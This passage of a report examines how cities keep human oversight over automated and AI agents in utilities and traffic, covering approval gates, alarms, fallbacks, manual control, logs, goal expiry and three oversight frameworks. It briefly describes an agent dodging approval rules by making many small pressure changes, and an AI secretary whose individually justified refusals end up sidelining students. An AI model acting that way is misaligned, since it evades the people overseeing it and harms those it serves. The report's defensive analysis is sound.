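Texas had a similar gap in February 2021. To save the grid during a severe freeze, utilities cut power to customers, including gas facilities that supplied power stations. Many of those facilities had not registered as critical customers. Comparing a list of gas sites with a list of circuits due for disconnection would have revealed the danger.

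Most evidence for joint audits comes from failures they might have prevented, and it is easy to find the relevant pair of settings in hindsight. An audit also goes out of date when an owner changes a setting, so the owners have to agree to tell each other when they change one.

### Approval for a few actions

An organization can reserve human approval for actions that are rare, harmful or hard to undo. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes that all of an organization's AI agents request approval through one separate component. The component's rules determine when an agent must ask, who may answer, what kind of answer is needed and how the request reaches that person. A utility could then tighten the rules for all its agents at once.

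If a water utility's agents took 500 actions a day and each proper review took six minutes, reviewing them all would take 50 hours a day. Reviewing only the 2 percent that staff could not undo by the next morning would take one hour, and a reviewer who gets ten requests a day is more likely to read them than one who gets 500.

The weak point is deciding which actions need approval. An agent that may lower water pressure by 2 psi without asking could do so ten times, so the rules have to cover the total change as well as each step. Cheng and Cheng also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may show that a system can safely automate them. It may equally mean that reviewers have tired of checking requests, which a utility could detect by occasionally inserting one they should refuse.

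The rules must also cover what happens when a person does not respond. The Maeslant Barrier continues its closure if the harbor does not confirm in time, because failing to close could be disastrous. Treating silence as a refusal would be safer for an action such as draining a reservoir.

### Alarms that arrive in time

Alarms can restore people's ability to intervene in time without requiring anyone to watch a screen. An escalating alarm goes to one person and, if that person does not respond, to the next. This works only if the alarm can pass through the whole chain, and someone can act on it, before the harm occurs.

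Suppose a lift station's pumps fail while 200 liters of sewage a minute flow in, and the well can hold 3,000 liters above the alarm level. The well overflows 15 minutes after the alarm. If the first operator does not answer within five minutes and the second then needs 20 minutes to drive there, help arrives ten minutes too late even though the alarm worked as planned. The utility would need room for 5,000 liters above the alarm level, or a backup pump that starts automatically.

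Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. A storm could likewise set off alarms at dozens of sewer stations at once. Control room staff can prepare by ranking alarms by how soon each station would overflow.

### When a safe stop is unsafe

If nobody can respond in time, a machine needs a fallback that works without human help. Designers often design the machine to stop, which may protect it and the people next to it but endanger others.

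When a traffic signal fails, its conflict monitor switches it to flashing red, which prevents conflicting greens. But suppose 1,800 vehicles an hour approach in two lanes, and only 1,200 can get through when drivers have to stop and take turns. The queue grows by ten vehicles a minute. At 7 meters per vehicle, it fills the 400 meters back to the previous junction in about 11 minutes. Even though the conflict monitor has worked correctly, the queue then blocks the cross traffic at that junction, including any ambulance.

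Germany found a similar problem in its electricity grid. It had required small solar installations to switch off when the frequency rose above 50.2 hertz. This was sensible for a single roof, because a high frequency means the grid has too much generation. But by about 2011, so many roofs had panels that several gigawatts could have disconnected at once, more than the 3 gigawatts that continental Europe's grid was prepared to lose suddenly. From 2012, Germany had the settings changed on a large number of installations so that they would not all switch off together.

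Engineers therefore have to test a fallback with as many machines as might use it at once. They can then spread the response out, as Germany did, or choose a different response, such as having robotaxis leave the traffic lane before they stop.

### Manual control that people can use

Manual controls let people intervene in time if the controls still work and enough people know how to use them. In December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to substations, closed breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. A company without manual controls or trained crews might have taken much longer.

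The number of crews can matter more than their skill. Suppose a utility with five crews loses automatic control of 60 lift stations. If each well takes two hours to fill and each visit takes 30 minutes including travel, one crew can keep four stations from overflowing, so the utility needs 15 crews. A drill at one station would show that staff know the procedure but would not reveal the shortage of crews.

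Sharma and Pursiainen call for exercises and simulation-based training because stress and too much information impair people's judgment in a crisis. They do not report how much such training improves performance in city control rooms. An operator could start to measure this by timing its drills, including some held at night and without warning.

### Logs and reports

Logs let people review automated actions later, but only if someone has time to read them. Traffic agencies can install software that records what signals and vehicle detectors do and calculates how well a junction is working. The National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) surveyed American state transport departments about such tools in 2025, and 42 replied. Only six had the conventional version at almost all their signals. Another 27 used it on important routes or in pilots, and seven had no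 version at all. The most common obstacle was a shortage of staff.

Reviewers with little time can check a random sample of actions, though a sample large enough to catch common errors can still miss rare ones. If one action in 100 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error. If one in 10,000 is wrong, the chance is only 3 percent. Reviewers should therefore also check every action that came close to a limit, every manual override and every complaint.

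Some errors are visible only when a reviewer looks at many actions together. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that declines meetings for a research leader. It has a good reason each time, but by the end of the week, most of the people it has turned away are students who needed supervision. An automated traffic controller could likewise have a good reason for every delay to pedestrians and still make one neighborhood wait longest all year.

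Incident reports can provide details missing from the logs, such as an operator's account of a confusing display. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and it removes their names before sharing the information. City operators could report near misses in the same way. These reports can reveal a hazard before it causes an accident, but they cannot show how common the hazard is, because people choose what to report.

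### Goals with an expiry date

Settings can stay in use after the conditions people chose them for have changed. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, a federal guide that a later edition has replaced, recommends reviewing signal timing every three to five years. It advises an earlier review if, for example, demand rises by 5 to 10 percent. An agency can spread the work by retiming a third of its signals each year.

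Many agencies did not keep to this schedule. FHWA's *Arterial Management Program* cites an older survey in which agencies rated themselves from 1 to 5 on regular reviews, and only 12 percent gave themselves the top score. Agencies can easily postpone a review that is only recommended, but if the goal has an expiry date, somebody has to approve it again or explain why not.

Expiry must not switch off essential equipment, because a protective relay that stopped working when its approval lapsed would be far more dangerous than one with an old setting. The system could instead return to a cautious plan, or keep running while the decision passes to a more senior official. A physical change could also trigger expiry instead of a date, such as every 10 centimeters of sea-level rise for the Maeslant Barrier.

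Renewal can become as routine as any other approval. Officials are more likely to reconsider a goal if they first have to look at results such as how long pedestrians waited or how often the barrier closed.

### Three proposals for combining the arrangements

Three recent proposals try to bring such arrangements into one scheme.

| | Sharma and Pursiainen | Baum and colleagues | Geray |
|---|---|---|---|
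| Problem | Which human role suits which function | What a person must settle before an agent acts | How autonomous each city system is and should be |
| Method | Match roles to speed, risk and consequences | Write down goals and limits, inspect the results, revise | Score, set a target, act, evaluate |
| Most useful for | Action approval and timely intervention | Goal-setting and later review | Taking stock of many systems |
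| Main weakness | Speed and consequences can point to different roles | Assumes one person in charge | Scores autonomy more precisely than safety |

Sharma and Pursiainen leave split-second grid tasks to machines and put people in command during a crisis. Between these extremes, people supervise steady operation and predictive maintenance, and they approve service restoration and other high-consequence decisions.

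The scheme is practical because it classifies individual functions instead of whole systems, but some functions fit two categories. Stopping a cascade of power failures has enormous consequences, which favors requiring human approval, but there is no time to get it. Under the scheme, restoring supply after a fault would also require approval, yet some American utilities already let software do it and have shortened outages. For routine faults, a utility might do better to check the switching rules in advance and require approval only in unusual conditions.

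People set rules and limits for an AI agent beforehand. Baum and colleagues call these the agent's "normative agenda", which also includes its purposes and the considerations it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case. The person in charge revises the agenda each time they inspect the agent's record. They must answer for any harm within their responsibility, even if they were not at fault.

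For this to work, the agenda has to include reasons as well as rules, people have to be able to compare the agent's record with it, and revisions have to reach the agent promptly. Baum and colleagues write that current agents do not appear to meet these conditions, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait where oversight depends on meeting them. They also acknowledge that a documented agenda and regular inspections could create an illusion of control if nobody acts on the findings.

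The account applies to one person who delegates work to an agent, and explicitly leaves out institutions and cases in which several people share oversight. A city is an institution, and its council, water department and vendor may each want something different from the same agent, so somebody would first have to settle whose agenda prevails.

Geray's guide is the only one of the three designed for a whole city. Officials answer nine questions about how a system perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and learns. They score each answer 0 if the capability is absent, 1 for human in the loop, 2 for human on the loop, 3 for human in command and 4 if no person is involved. They separately assess factors including safety, accountability, reliability and the quality of human intervention.

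The method has four steps. The city establishes its current position, chooses a target for each system, carries out a plan to close the gap, and evaluates the results before starting again. The first step is useful on its own because it requires officials to list their systems, owners and dependencies, which few cities seem to have done. Geray says the highest level of autonomy is not always best and that people should remain involved in some systems' decisions. But the third step's title refers to enhancing the extent of autonomy, which could encourage officials to treat a higher score as progress.

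### A single score for a city

The guide also suggests averaging the scores of individual systems across the city, with more weight for critical systems if the city wishes.

| System | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | 2 | 1 |
| Street lighting | 2 | 1 |
| Waste collection | 2 | 2 |
| Sewers | 2 | 2 |
| Water pressure | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In City B, nobody can override the software that controls water pressure, and nobody has tested what happens if it fails. The city's average score does not show this. Counting water pressure three times as much as each other system raises the score to 2.6, but readers still cannot tell from it which system lacks a safeguard or what that safeguard is. Geray recognizes the problem and advises cities to publish risk profiles and other findings alongside any average.

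Reporting only the highest score would not help either, because every city with protective relays would get a 4, even though relays are safer without human intervention. The score measures how far people are from the action, which can be harmless or dangerous.

A city-wide average might help track how quickly a city automates, but a list would be more useful for oversight. For each system that acts without approval, it could give the worst harm the system could do, the person who can stop it, the date of the last successful fallback test and the date when the system's goal expires. Officials in City B could start with the missing entries for water pressure.
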